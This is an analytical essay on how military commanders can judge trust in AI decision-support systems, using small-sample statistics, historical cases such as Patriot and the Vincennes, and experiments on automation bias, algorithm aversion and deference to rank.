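Suppose a system has come through *n* exercises without a failure, and call its true failure rate *p*. If the exercises are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the luckier the run would have to be. By convention, statisticians stop taking a value of *p* seriously once the run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance, so the upper bound lies where

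(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 33% | 28% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A system that completes thirty exercises without failing could still have a failure rate of almost one in ten, although its record would impress most headquarters. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule behind this estimate, known as the rule of three, to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their first series of keyhole operations. They reminded surgeons that a complication they had not yet seen could still happen.

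The bound is a worst case, but it is easily mistaken for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it out of caution can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the brigade's existing method of finding command posts fails 5 per cent of the time, and a new system has not failed in thirty trials. A commander who compares 5 per cent with the bound of 10 per cent will keep the old method. But if every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely before the trials, the new system's expected failure rate after them is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent, so the commander has kept the method that will probably fail more often.

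Winkler and colleagues would rather be "candid than conservative", which means using whatever else is known. A crude way to do that is to pool the new trials with earlier ones. If a closely related system failed twice in ten trials, adding the thirty clean exercises gives 2 failures in 40, or 5 per cent. If it failed once in fifty, adding the same thirty gives 1 in 80, a little over 1 per cent. Somebody has to decide which earlier trials are comparable, and a commander's general attitude to machines can easily influence that decision.

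### When thirty exercises are fewer than thirty trials

The rule requires independent events and a constant probability of failure, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. Military exercises often satisfy neither condition. In DASH 2, an earlier experiment in the Air Force series, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War, but for only about 20 problems. If all 6,000 had been sound, counting them as separate trials would put the failure rate below 0.05 per cent. But a program that misreads a problem will tend to get all 300 or so of its solutions to that problem wrong, so it is safer to count 20 trials, which raises the bound to 15 per cent.

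The probability of failure also changes whenever engineers change the software. In one case in DASH 2, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. A track record therefore applies only to one version of a system and one configuration of everything connected to it. Pfaff reports that during the Ivy Sting exercises, the US Army's NGC2 network grew from one firing system linked to one command node to three firing systems linked to six command nodes. The early exercises are weak evidence, at best, about the later network.

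Even independent trials of an unchanged system provide little evidence of how it will perform in war if the trials don't resemble war. An Air Force test from 2021 is still the standard example. Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, describes an experimental target-recognition program that did well with data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time.

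The famous 90 per cent was the confidence score the program gave its own answers, not a measured success rate, and three-quarters of those answers were wrong. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. The researcher and former naval aviator Missy Cummings calls such systems brittle because they learn from too many images of one kind, taken from one vantage point, and cannot cope with another. A classifier's confidence score usually reflects how much better one label matches the image than the other labels do, so it can stay high even when the whole image is unlike anything in the training set. Because the test changed both the angle and the number of missiles, it cannot show which change caused the errors. It also reveals little about the accuracy of software in 2026, but a commander who sees "90 per cent" on a screen today should still ask whether it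 is a measured success rate or the program's confidence in its own answer.

The Patriot air defence system shows the same gap between tests and war, and in this case people died. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) lists its tests before the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not included. Even 300 simulated flights without an error would have been consistent with an error rate of 1 per cent, which would mean errors on 200 of every 20,000 flights past a Patriot battery.

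During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three aviators. Nine successes in nine attempts are still consistent with a failure rate of 28 per cent at hitting missiles. They do not show whether the system could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft, which is a different task. Yet the successes raised confidence in the system as a whole, and Razin and Alexander count that confidence among the causes of the shootdowns.

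### Why military records stay thin

Browne and Bailey think that justified confidence in a combat AI system may take thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. Real operations will seldom provide that many. In 2022 RUSI described military experience with AI as still limited in many areas. CSET now recommends installing decision-support software in command centres during real operations, partly to give its engineers the operational feedback they lack. Images are also scarce, because developers can't film Russian air-defence missiles on request the way a driverless-car company can film more pedestrians. They make up the shortage with synthetic images generated from real ones, which may well have the same gaps as the originals.

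Feedback is slow because the most useful part arrives last. Under the US Army's targeting procedure, as Pfaff describes it, staff assess the physical damage, then whether the target still functions, then the effect on the wider enemy system. If the brigade strikes the two-storey building, a drone can confirm within minutes that it has collapsed. It takes longer to establish whether a headquarters has stopped working, since radio silence could also mean that the enemy has moved or changed frequency. The effect on the enemy's campaign may never become clear. The intelligence staff leads the damage assessment, so the people who recommended a strike have a large say in whether it counts as a success. This is a sensible use of their expertise, but it makes the record less independent of the trustee than it looks.

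Outcomes also depend on more than the recommendation. If the enemy withdraws after a strike, it may have been planning to withdraw anyway. If the strike fails, the cause may be the weapon, the weather or a delay in approval. Recommendations that the commander rejected produce no result, so the record covers only the advice that somebody found convincing.

The enemy also learns from a system's results. After losing three command posts to a system that looks for antennas, a competent opponent will put antennas on empty buildings and run its headquarters from somewhere without any. The system's failure rate then rises because its earlier results were good. A surgeon's past success doesn't raise the complication rate in this way, which is probably the most basic reason why a rule from medical statistics can only be a starting point for a commander.

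### Puzzles, mysteries and fit

The discussion so far assumes that somebody eventually finds out whether the system was right. Pfaff doubts that this holds for the advice commanders most want, and uses the distinction between puzzles and mysteries drawn by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, which more data and computing power can help to find, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution. Whether the object in an image is a tank is a puzzle, but the enemy commander's intentions and how the brigade should respond to them are mysteries.

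Pfaff accepts the usual approach, which philosophers call computational reliabilism, for puzzles. It holds that people may believe a system's output if there are good indicators of reliability: checks that the model is correct, robustness under varied conditions, a history of success and failure, and experts who can judge all of these. He thinks the approach fails for mysteries, because past performance offers little assurance in a situation that has never arisen, and an accurate output may still be useless. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help either, since, as he points out, a sound plan can fail and a bad one can succeed.

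This is persuasive about plans but not about forecasts, which can be tested in groups. Pfaff is right that finding the wood empty does not disprove the single claim "there is probably a supply depot in that wood". But suppose a system gives 80 per cent to each of twenty forecasts of where enemy units will be in two days' time, and ten come true. If the forecasts were independent and 80 per cent were the right figure, a score that poor would turn up about once in 400 times. Forecasts that name a place and a date are therefore puzzles whose answers can be checked later. No one can check how the brigade would have fared if the commander had left the building alone.

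Plans also contain puzzles. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a US Army War College wargame of July 2025 in which a team asked a language model for help with its plan. The answer looked valid but ignored the limits on the team's resources, which the players realised only half an hour into the game. Checking whether a force has the resources for its plan is largely arithmetic, so someone could have done it at once, even if the enemy's reaction remained a mystery.

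Pfaff proposes to deal with the part that nobody can check by judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits the operational environment. The idea comes from biology. A mosquito has little capacity for thought, but it can sense what it needs to survive where it lives. Pfaff argues that a headquarters likewise needs to understand its surroundings well enough to act, and better than the enemy does.

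The monograph opens with an example that illustrates its three tests. Software flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too dispersed for defence and too irregular for an attack. Representation concerns whether the system detected this oddity and presented it in a usable form. Inference concerns how the oddity is explained. Soldiers in the operations centre suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences, and they look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea. Adaptation concerns whether they revise their assessment, and the decisions that rest on it, as evidence comes in.

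| Test of fit | What staffs would score | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Accuracy and level of detail, anomalies found, display of uncertainty, whether people understand the picture | Mostly facts that further reconnaissance could establish |
| Inference | How well each hypothesis explains the evidence, agrees with other knowledge and supports action | Human judgement |
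| Adaptation | Quality of decisions, response to new information, readiness to reconsider goals | Outcomes over many cycles |

### Strategy that the commander cannot follow

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) consider a harder case, in which the commander can neither verify the advice nor understand it. They expect advanced AI to devise better strategies than people can in some complex domains, and the most creative strategies to be the hardest to understand. Asking for an explanation may not help, because the system can give a plausible but false one. The commander must then either act on advice that seems wrong or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who acts on such advice.

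Their historical parallel is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. General Grant proposed to cut his army loose from its supply lines and march deep into enemy territory. General Sherman, his subordinate, thought the plan reckless but carried it out, and Vicksburg fell. The episode illustrates trust well, since Sherman knew Grant and had reason to rely on his judgement. But it is weak evidence that baffling plans deserve a hearing, because it is a single success and such essays seldom mention generals who abandoned their supplies and lost their armies. Pfaff allows that Grant may just have been gambling under political pressure.

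The other parallel is move 37 in the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as pivotal. It is better evidence that a machine can find sound ideas that experts miss. But Go has fixed rules and a final score, so AlphaGo could test its moves in an enormous number of practice games. A program can practise war only in a simulation, and what wins there may not win a real war.

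Hill and Blair propose justifying trust without explanation by adapting a check from the artillery, which fires only when independently calculated solutions agree within a tolerance. Several independently developed AI systems would work on the same problem, and their recommendation would go to the commander if they agreed. If they disagreed, people would investigate why, as gunners use missed shots to correct their aim.

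The scheme would catch many blunders, and disagreement between systems is a useful warning that is easy to obtain. Agreement is harder to interpret. Two gunnery teams solve the same equations of motion, and those equations govern where the shell lands. Strategic models have no such equations in common, but they may well share training data, in which case they can agree because they have made the same mistake. The scheme is also poorly suited to the problem it is meant to solve. If only one of five systems finds the equivalent of Grant's plan, the other four will disagree with it, and the decision goes back to people who by assumption cannot follow the reasoning.

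Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that language models suit planning at the higher levels of war, where they see no stable patterns for a model to learn. They also found the models unreliable at calculation and at reasoning about terrain. They call their wargame evidence anecdotal, and it came from a system running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the findings about calculation are already old. The lack of stable patterns is a more lasting objection, but it is also a reason to doubt what a general learns from experience.

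The Air Force has considered avoiding such advice for now. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, a general in charge of its battle-network programmes, favours narrow uses in which operators have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. This limits machines to work that people can judge, but it gives up the surprising strategies that Hill and Blair hope for. If they are right about those strategies, an enemy may pursue them.

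### Whether anyone can measure fit

Fit can be partly measured, but the measurable part looks a lot like reliability. For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were real) with recall (the share of real anomalies that set off an alarm). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. If a system raises twelve alarms, eight of them real, and misses two other anomalies, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.8, and its F1 score is about 0.73. Somebody has to know which anomalies were real to compute this, so the score is a track record, with the same problems of small numbers and changing enemies.

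For inference, staff would list competing hypotheses, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score how far each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. This is good discipline, but high scores may not go with good decisions, because people do the scoring and one criterion is compatibility with existing knowledge and doctrine. Sherman would have given Grant's plan a low mark on that criterion. A fluent but false explanation could also score well for intelligibility.

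Pfaff's account of adaptation relies openly on outcomes. He counts output that enabled good decisions as clear evidence of good fit, though he has also argued that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a decision. He concedes that nobody can fully determine fit before acting, and asks whether anyone could ever know that a reliable fit had been achieved. He answers that a "good-enough" fit, meaning one better than any competitor's, is sufficient, and that staffs should rescore every measure in each cycle and watch the trend. But a commander learns whose fit was better largely by fighting, and a trend takes many cycles to establish, while the enemy is changing too. Pfaff notes in the commentary that a predator need not catch everything it chases. The comparison with animals is limited, though, because a predator that misses goes hungry, while a brigade that picks the wrong building kills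 the people inside.

So fit shifts the problem more than it solves it, but the shift is useful. It means assessing the headquarters rather than the model, and a staff that never questions a sound model can still make bad decisions. It also directs attention to behaviour that people can observe before the outcome of a battle is known. An exercise director could plant a false report about the two-storey building, correct it an hour later, and see whether the staff and the software abandon the conclusions they drew from it. This is a fair test of adaptation with a right answer. If the headquarters passed it thirty times in a row, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 10 per cent.

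## How the trustor's propensity and biases shape trust

Two commanders who have watched a system complete the same thirty exercises without a failure may still disagree about whether to act on its advice. One expects machines to work, while the other has spent twenty years watching radios and generators break down. In the 1995 model of Mayer and colleagues, part of this difference comes from propensity, a person's general readiness to trust. Propensity isn't an error, because a person without evidence has to start with some expectation. A bias is a habit of misusing evidence, and it can mislead even a commander whose starting expectations were sensible.

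### Questionnaires about people and about machines

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divide trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, situational trust varies with the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Dispositional trust is another name for propensity, and researchers measure it by asking people how much they agree with general statements. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), a study of software that turns plain-language questions into database queries, used a six-item questionnaire about machines, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An older questionnaire by Mayer and Davis is about trust in people. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues (2020) quote one of its items in *Do you still trust me?*: "Most experts tell the truth about the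 limits of their knowledge."

A commander who trusts people easily will probably question an intelligence officer less closely, but may or may not go as easy on software. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) compared the tendency to trust people with the tendency to trust machines in 669 British adults. The researchers collected 609 items from 52 existing scales, picked the best, and worded each one both for humans and for automated systems. The items covered competence, benevolence, integrity and "trusting stance", which means trusting by default and feeling comfortable doing so. The two tendencies correlated at 0.45, so they share about a fifth of their variation (0.45 squared is about 0.2). An officer's readiness to trust people is therefore only a weak predictor of how the officer will treat a machine.

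The machine questionnaire was better than the human one at predicting how trustworthy participants found two robots they saw in short videos, and whether they would want to use them. It was no better at predicting how much of £10 participants would give to a stranger or an unfamiliar robot in an imaginary money game. Participants also thought that about 35 per cent of the items on benevolence and integrity made no sense for machines, yet their answers to those items fitted the pattern of the rest, so people apparently have opinions about a machine's benevolence even when they deny it can have any.

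Interpreting a given score is harder. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people about police facial recognition or face-scan payments, and matched their scores on a nine-item questionnaire to phrases such as "I mostly trust it". They treat a moderate to high score as healthy and the very highest as a possible sign of too much trust. This is an assumption, because the respondents had only watched a video and nobody checked whether their trust was deserved. They also warn that scores depend heavily on context, so a headquarters that gave its staff such a questionnaire shouldn't set a pass mark.

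### Propensity as a prior belief

Propensity matters most at the start, when the trustor has little other information. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes trust in a new system as vague and unstable at first, and steadier as knowledge builds up. Propensity is similar to a prior belief in statistics, which is what someone expects before seeing the data.

In this invented example, two commanders hold different beliefs about how often a machine's recommendations turn out well. Each belief is a Beta distribution, described by two numbers that work like counts of successes and failures already seen. The believer starts at Beta(9,1), as if nine of ten earlier recommendations had turned out well, and the sceptic starts at Beta(1,9). Each real success adds one to the first number, and each real failure adds one to the second. The expected success rate is the first number divided by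 the sum of both. After 18 successes in 20 trials, the believer is at Beta(27,3) and expects a success rate of 27/30, while the sceptic is at Beta(19,11) and expects 19/30.

| Trials | Successes | Believer expects | Sceptic expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The gap after *n* trials is 8/(10 + *n*), whatever the results. Suppose both commanders act only on advice that they expect to be right at least 80 per cent of the time. The believer would act on the system's first recommendation, but the sceptic would need 70 trials at this rate of success before doing so. Few military systems collect 70 independent, realistic trials before somebody changes the software, so propensity could easily influence decisions for most of a system's service life.

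The believer seems the better judge in the table only because the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If it succeeded half the time, then after 10 successes in 20 trials the believer would expect a success rate of 0.63 and the sceptic 0.37, which are equally far from the truth. Beliefs also differ in firmness. A commander at Beta(90,10) also starts out expecting 0.90, but would still expect 0.83 after the same 20 trials. Propensity questionnaires mostly measure how much people trust machines, not how readily they would change their minds, so they would probably not distinguish this commander from the ordinary believer.

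People sometimes behave roughly like this. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a Beta distribution to predict the trust of 39 people who looked for threats with the help of four simulated drones. The predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their model a failure can count for more than a success, as it did for most participants, and this lowers the level at which trust settles. If a failure weighs two and a half times as much as a success, as in one of their examples, trust in a system that is right 90 per cent of the time settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.25), or about 0.78, whatever the person's initial trust.

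Not everyone adjusts their trust as the model predicts. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people steer a marker with a joystick while checking drone photographs for a human figure. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each of 100 trials, and participants rated their trust in it at the end. The ratings fell into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust much as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" trusted the detector very little throughout. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to have expected less of the technology beforehand. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, also found low expectations among disbelievers, who were less extroverted and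 less agreeable than the others.

Disbelieving the detector was fairly reasonable in Chung and Yang's experiment. At the lowest setting it was right in 62 per cent of trials, but only 8 of its 44 danger alerts were real, whereas 54 of its 56 all-clears were correct. The best policy was to check the alerts and accept the all-clears. A single rating of trust in the detector can't capture that difference. A commander may similarly have good reason to trust a system when it rules out a building as a command post but doubt it when it identifies one.

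Researchers disagree about how completely the effect of propensity fades. Gibson and colleagues cite earlier work in which propensity affected how trustworthy people found automation before they used it, but not after long use. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), propensity still predicted trust after 40 trials with an automated aid, as did the aid's actual reliability. These findings needn't conflict, because the believer and the sceptic would still be 0.16 apart after 40 trials, and a large enough study would detect that difference.

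### Automation bias

Automation bias means favouring a machine's output over contrary evidence, or failing to look for such evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the two kinds of error this bias produces. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a commander strikes a family home because software labelled it a command post. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

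Automation bias saves people the time and attention needed to check a machine's answer. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more errors from this bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who never catch a mistake probably stop looking for one, so a run of good strikes that justifies trusting a system also makes it less likely that anyone will notice the first bad one.

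*Automation Induced Complacency Potential* tested ten new questionnaire items on 475 people online and found that attitudes to monitoring automation were distinct from propensity to trust. Those attitudes correlated at −0.42 with complacency in hypothetical situations. A commander who likes machines but believes in checking them may therefore be safer than one who is wary of machines and finds checking tedious, although answers about imagined situations are only modest evidence of what people do.

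The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task is reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024). Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. In each of ten rounds, they then had only 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. They were told either that this adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained.

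In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. After AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a modest amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. On this account, complete novices are wary of AI, beginners know enough to be impressed, and more experienced people also know how it fails.

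The explanation is plausible, but the curve shows how often people relied on the advice, not how often they were wrong. The main measure counts switching to a correct recommendation the same as switching to a wrong one, so the drop from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that experienced people were better at spotting bad advice or that they ignored more advice of every kind. Another result supports the first reading. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately, rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86. Participants' AI background was not assigned by the study, and people who seek out AI may differ in other ways too.

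In the same study, participants with above-average general trust in AI were much more likely to switch when the algorithm was described as extensively tested. The description made less difference to those with below-average trust. These more sceptical participants gave less weight to evidence in the machine's favour, unlike the sceptic in the Beta illustration, who starts with less trust than the believer but gives new evidence the same weight. Telling a doubtful commander about a system's test programme may therefore raise their trust less than its supplier hopes.

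Self-confidence reduced participants' reliance on the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. Relying less on advice is sensible if confidence reflects skill, as it could here because participants received prompt feedback. Commanders seldom get such prompt feedback on their judgement of enemy intentions.

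### West Point cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn studied civilians, arguing that civilians and soldiers should not differ much at identifying aircraft. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 20 times out of 516, or 3.9 per cent. The comparison group did so 143 times out of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent.

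Those totals understate how common the error was because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. They estimated error rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, so the cadets' rate was still less than half the public's. During practice, the cadets had also identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, so they probably began with more correct answers that bad advice could change.

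The study found no such difference in algorithm aversion, which it measured as failing to follow correct AI advice. The rates were 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures deserve less weight because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 519 rounds, close to the 516 in the analysis. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, against 1,592 in the analysis. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. True aversion would then be lower than reported, and the two groups may have differed.

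The study's design can't show that West Point's training made cadets less prone to automation bias than the public, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Training may have contributed, since all cadets learn the basics of working with AI and the academy made humans and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. But the study did not randomly assign people to attend West Point or test the cadets before they arrived. The academy selects its students, the cadets who took part were volunteers (45 per cent of those invited), and 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI tools such as ChatGPT.

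The study's statistics are some evidence against AI education as the explanation. Cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background and the public 0.25, but the index did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for it. Propensity to trust doesn't explain the gap either, since average general trust in AI was nearly the same for cadets (0.61) and the public (0.59). Something else about the cadets made the difference, perhaps military training in general, the sort of person who gets into West Point, or how seriously cadets take a task that resembles their future job.

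Kahn and colleagues also see good calibration in how cadets were more willing to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Giving weight to testing is a sensible habit, but in this experiment chance decided whether the advice was right, so relying on the description could not make anyone's trust more accurate.

The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. Horowitz was more cautious, telling Defense One that the results suggest such training could be effective and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. A stronger test would give the AI course to a random half of a class and run the aircraft task on everyone before and after. It would also be useful to know how tired officers perform when a wrong answer has more serious consequences than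 losing part of the small course credit the cadets received for taking part.

### Aversion to algorithms

Someone with algorithm aversion rejects a machine's advice in favour of human judgement despite evidence that the machine would do better. This is partly because people judge a machine's mistakes harshly. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which distrust increased once a system had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. High stakes seem to strengthen the aversion. According to an essay for the Modern War Institute, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found in 2017 that soldiers who direct air strikes preferred manned aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. If the findings are right, greater risk can't fully explain the preference, since it should have made the soldiers warier of both kinds of aircraft. They may have been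 judging intent, believing that a pilot overhead would care more about the troops.

Aversion can kill people, as automation bias can. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. Advice to be more sceptical of machines would have been bad for this crew, though good for the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted their system too much.

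### The belief that machines are perfect or useless

The "perfect automation schema", the belief that machines work perfectly or not at all, can turn excessive trust into excessive distrust almost at once. Suppose an operator thinks that a system is either infallible or no better than a coin toss. After fifty successes in a row, the operator is almost certain that it is infallible. One failure then rules that out, and the operator's expected success rate drops from nearly 1 to 0.5. With a Beta(9,1) prior, the same failure would lower the expected success rate only from 0.98 to 0.97. The operator's reasoning is valid, but it starts from a belief that excludes the most likely possibility, that the system is good but sometimes wrong.

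Some people seem to trust machines more than humans at first. When Horowitz and Kahn described an adviser as still in training, participants followed it more often if it was an algorithm than if it was a human analyst. About 46 per cent of participants agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people.

Gibson and colleagues' experiment gives less support to the second half of the schema, the sudden collapse. In the experiment, 49 students lent money to a human or a robot partner that later broke a promise to repay, and trust fell about equally in both cases. If the students had expected perfection from the robot, their trust in it should have fallen further. This is a weak test, however, because the sample was small, the researchers had told students that the robot behaved in a "self-preserving" way, and a broken promise is not much like a malfunction.

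### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount evidence against it. A commander who thinks a two-storey building is a command post may ask the staff what supports the system's recommendation but never what counts against it, and may check the system's sources only when the system disagrees.

Bias matters more than propensity in the long run, as a change to the Beta illustration shows. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time, but the believer dismisses half of its failures as bad luck and the sceptic dismisses half of its successes as easy cases. With enough trials, the believer's expectation settles at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or 0.82, and the sceptic's at 0.35/(0.35 + 0.3), or 0.54. Experience should have corrected their initial propensities, but more trials won't bring them to agree because each keeps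 discounting part of the same record.

Confirmation bias also makes it harder to tell what experiments on aversion have measured. Participants in the aircraft task gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Those who then kept a wrong answer may have distrusted the algorithm or been attached to their first answer, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two. Answering first probably affected the results for automation bias as well. In many headquarters, the commander will see the machine's label on the map before forming a view, so any attachment to a first answer will favour the machine, and error rates could be higher than in the experiment.

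### Deference to rank

Armed forces teach people to obey, so soldiers may treat rank as evidence that someone is right. It often is some evidence, because senior officers usually have more experience. It becomes a bias when a junior officer gives more weight to a general's impression of an image than to the assessment of an analyst who has studied it all morning. Junior officers may also judge soundly but keep their doubts from the commander because their superiors write their performance reports.

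Nobody in the aircraft experiment had a rank, but one result points in the same direction. Participants who had done well in practice were generally less likely to change their answers. But when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training, participants switched about 24 per cent of the time, regardless of how well they had done in practice. The analyst's reputation for expertise apparently cancelled the effect of the participants' own skill, and a colonel's rank might well do the same.

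Rank and automation bias can reinforce each other. Once a general has publicly backed a new decision-support system, a captain who questions its output is also questioning the general. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing orders tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the senior officers who wrote the orders, not from the operator's bias. Experiments that test individuals alone at a screen can't detect these effects of rank and standing orders.

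Deference also gives the commander worse evidence. Suppose three staff officers independently check the system's recommendation on the two-storey building, and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that it is wrong. The chance that at least one of them notices is 87.5 per cent. If the most senior officer speaks first and the other two simply agree, the chance drops to 50 per cent, although the commander still sees three officers in agreement.

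## How officers weigh the variables together

Even an unbiased commander has to reach a single decision from several judgements of the same adviser. Suppose the brigade's intelligence officer is honest, wants the brigade to succeed and reads imagery very well, but has been wrong about four of the last five command posts. The commander must still either strike the two-storey building or leave it alone. Mayer and colleagues left open how far the other qualities can make up for a weakness like this.

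### Three rules and two advisers

The commander compares this officer, A, with a colleague, B, who is decent at everything but not outstanding at anything. The commander scores both from 0 to 1 on each trustee variable (the numbers are invented) and can combine each officer's scores by taking their average, product or minimum.

| | Integrity | Intent | Ability | Results | Average | Product | Minimum |
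|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.7 |

A leads on the average, but B leads on the product and the minimum. A's lead is fragile. The average gives each of the four variables a weight of 25 per cent, and B overtakes if results count for more than two-sevenths of the total, about 29 per cent. To draw level with B, A would need a results score of 0.33 under the product and 0.7 under the minimum.

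The choice of rule also affects what a commander should do about A's weakness. Suppose training could raise any one of A's scores by 0.1. The average goes up by 0.025 whichever score it is. The product goes from 0.146 to 0.219 if the training improves results, but only to 0.162 if it improves another score. The minimum rises only if results improve.

### What would justify each rule

Averaging scores makes sense when they all measure the same thing imperfectly. If four former superiors rate an officer's judgement, their errors will partly cancel out. But integrity and ability are different things, and honesty won't correct a misread image. An average could still be reasonable for choosing a staff officer for a year of varied work, where honesty helps with some tasks and technical skill with others, but a single strike recommendation requires both at once.

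If each score is the probability that nothing goes wrong on that count, and advice is sound only if nothing goes wrong on any count, then the product is the probability of sound advice, provided the four kinds of failure are independent. Engineers calculate the reliability of a chain of components in the same way. But independence is doubtful, since an officer who wants credit is also more likely to slant the facts. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the probability that none occurs is the lowest score. If they overlap as little as possible, it is the sum of the scores minus 3, or zero if that is negative, as it is for both officers. So a commander who does not know how the failures are related can conclude only that the probability of sound advice is between 0 and 0.2 for A and between 0 and 0.7 for B.

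This reading fits past results least well, because they aren't something that can fail during the next strike, and multiplying by them can count the same failures twice.

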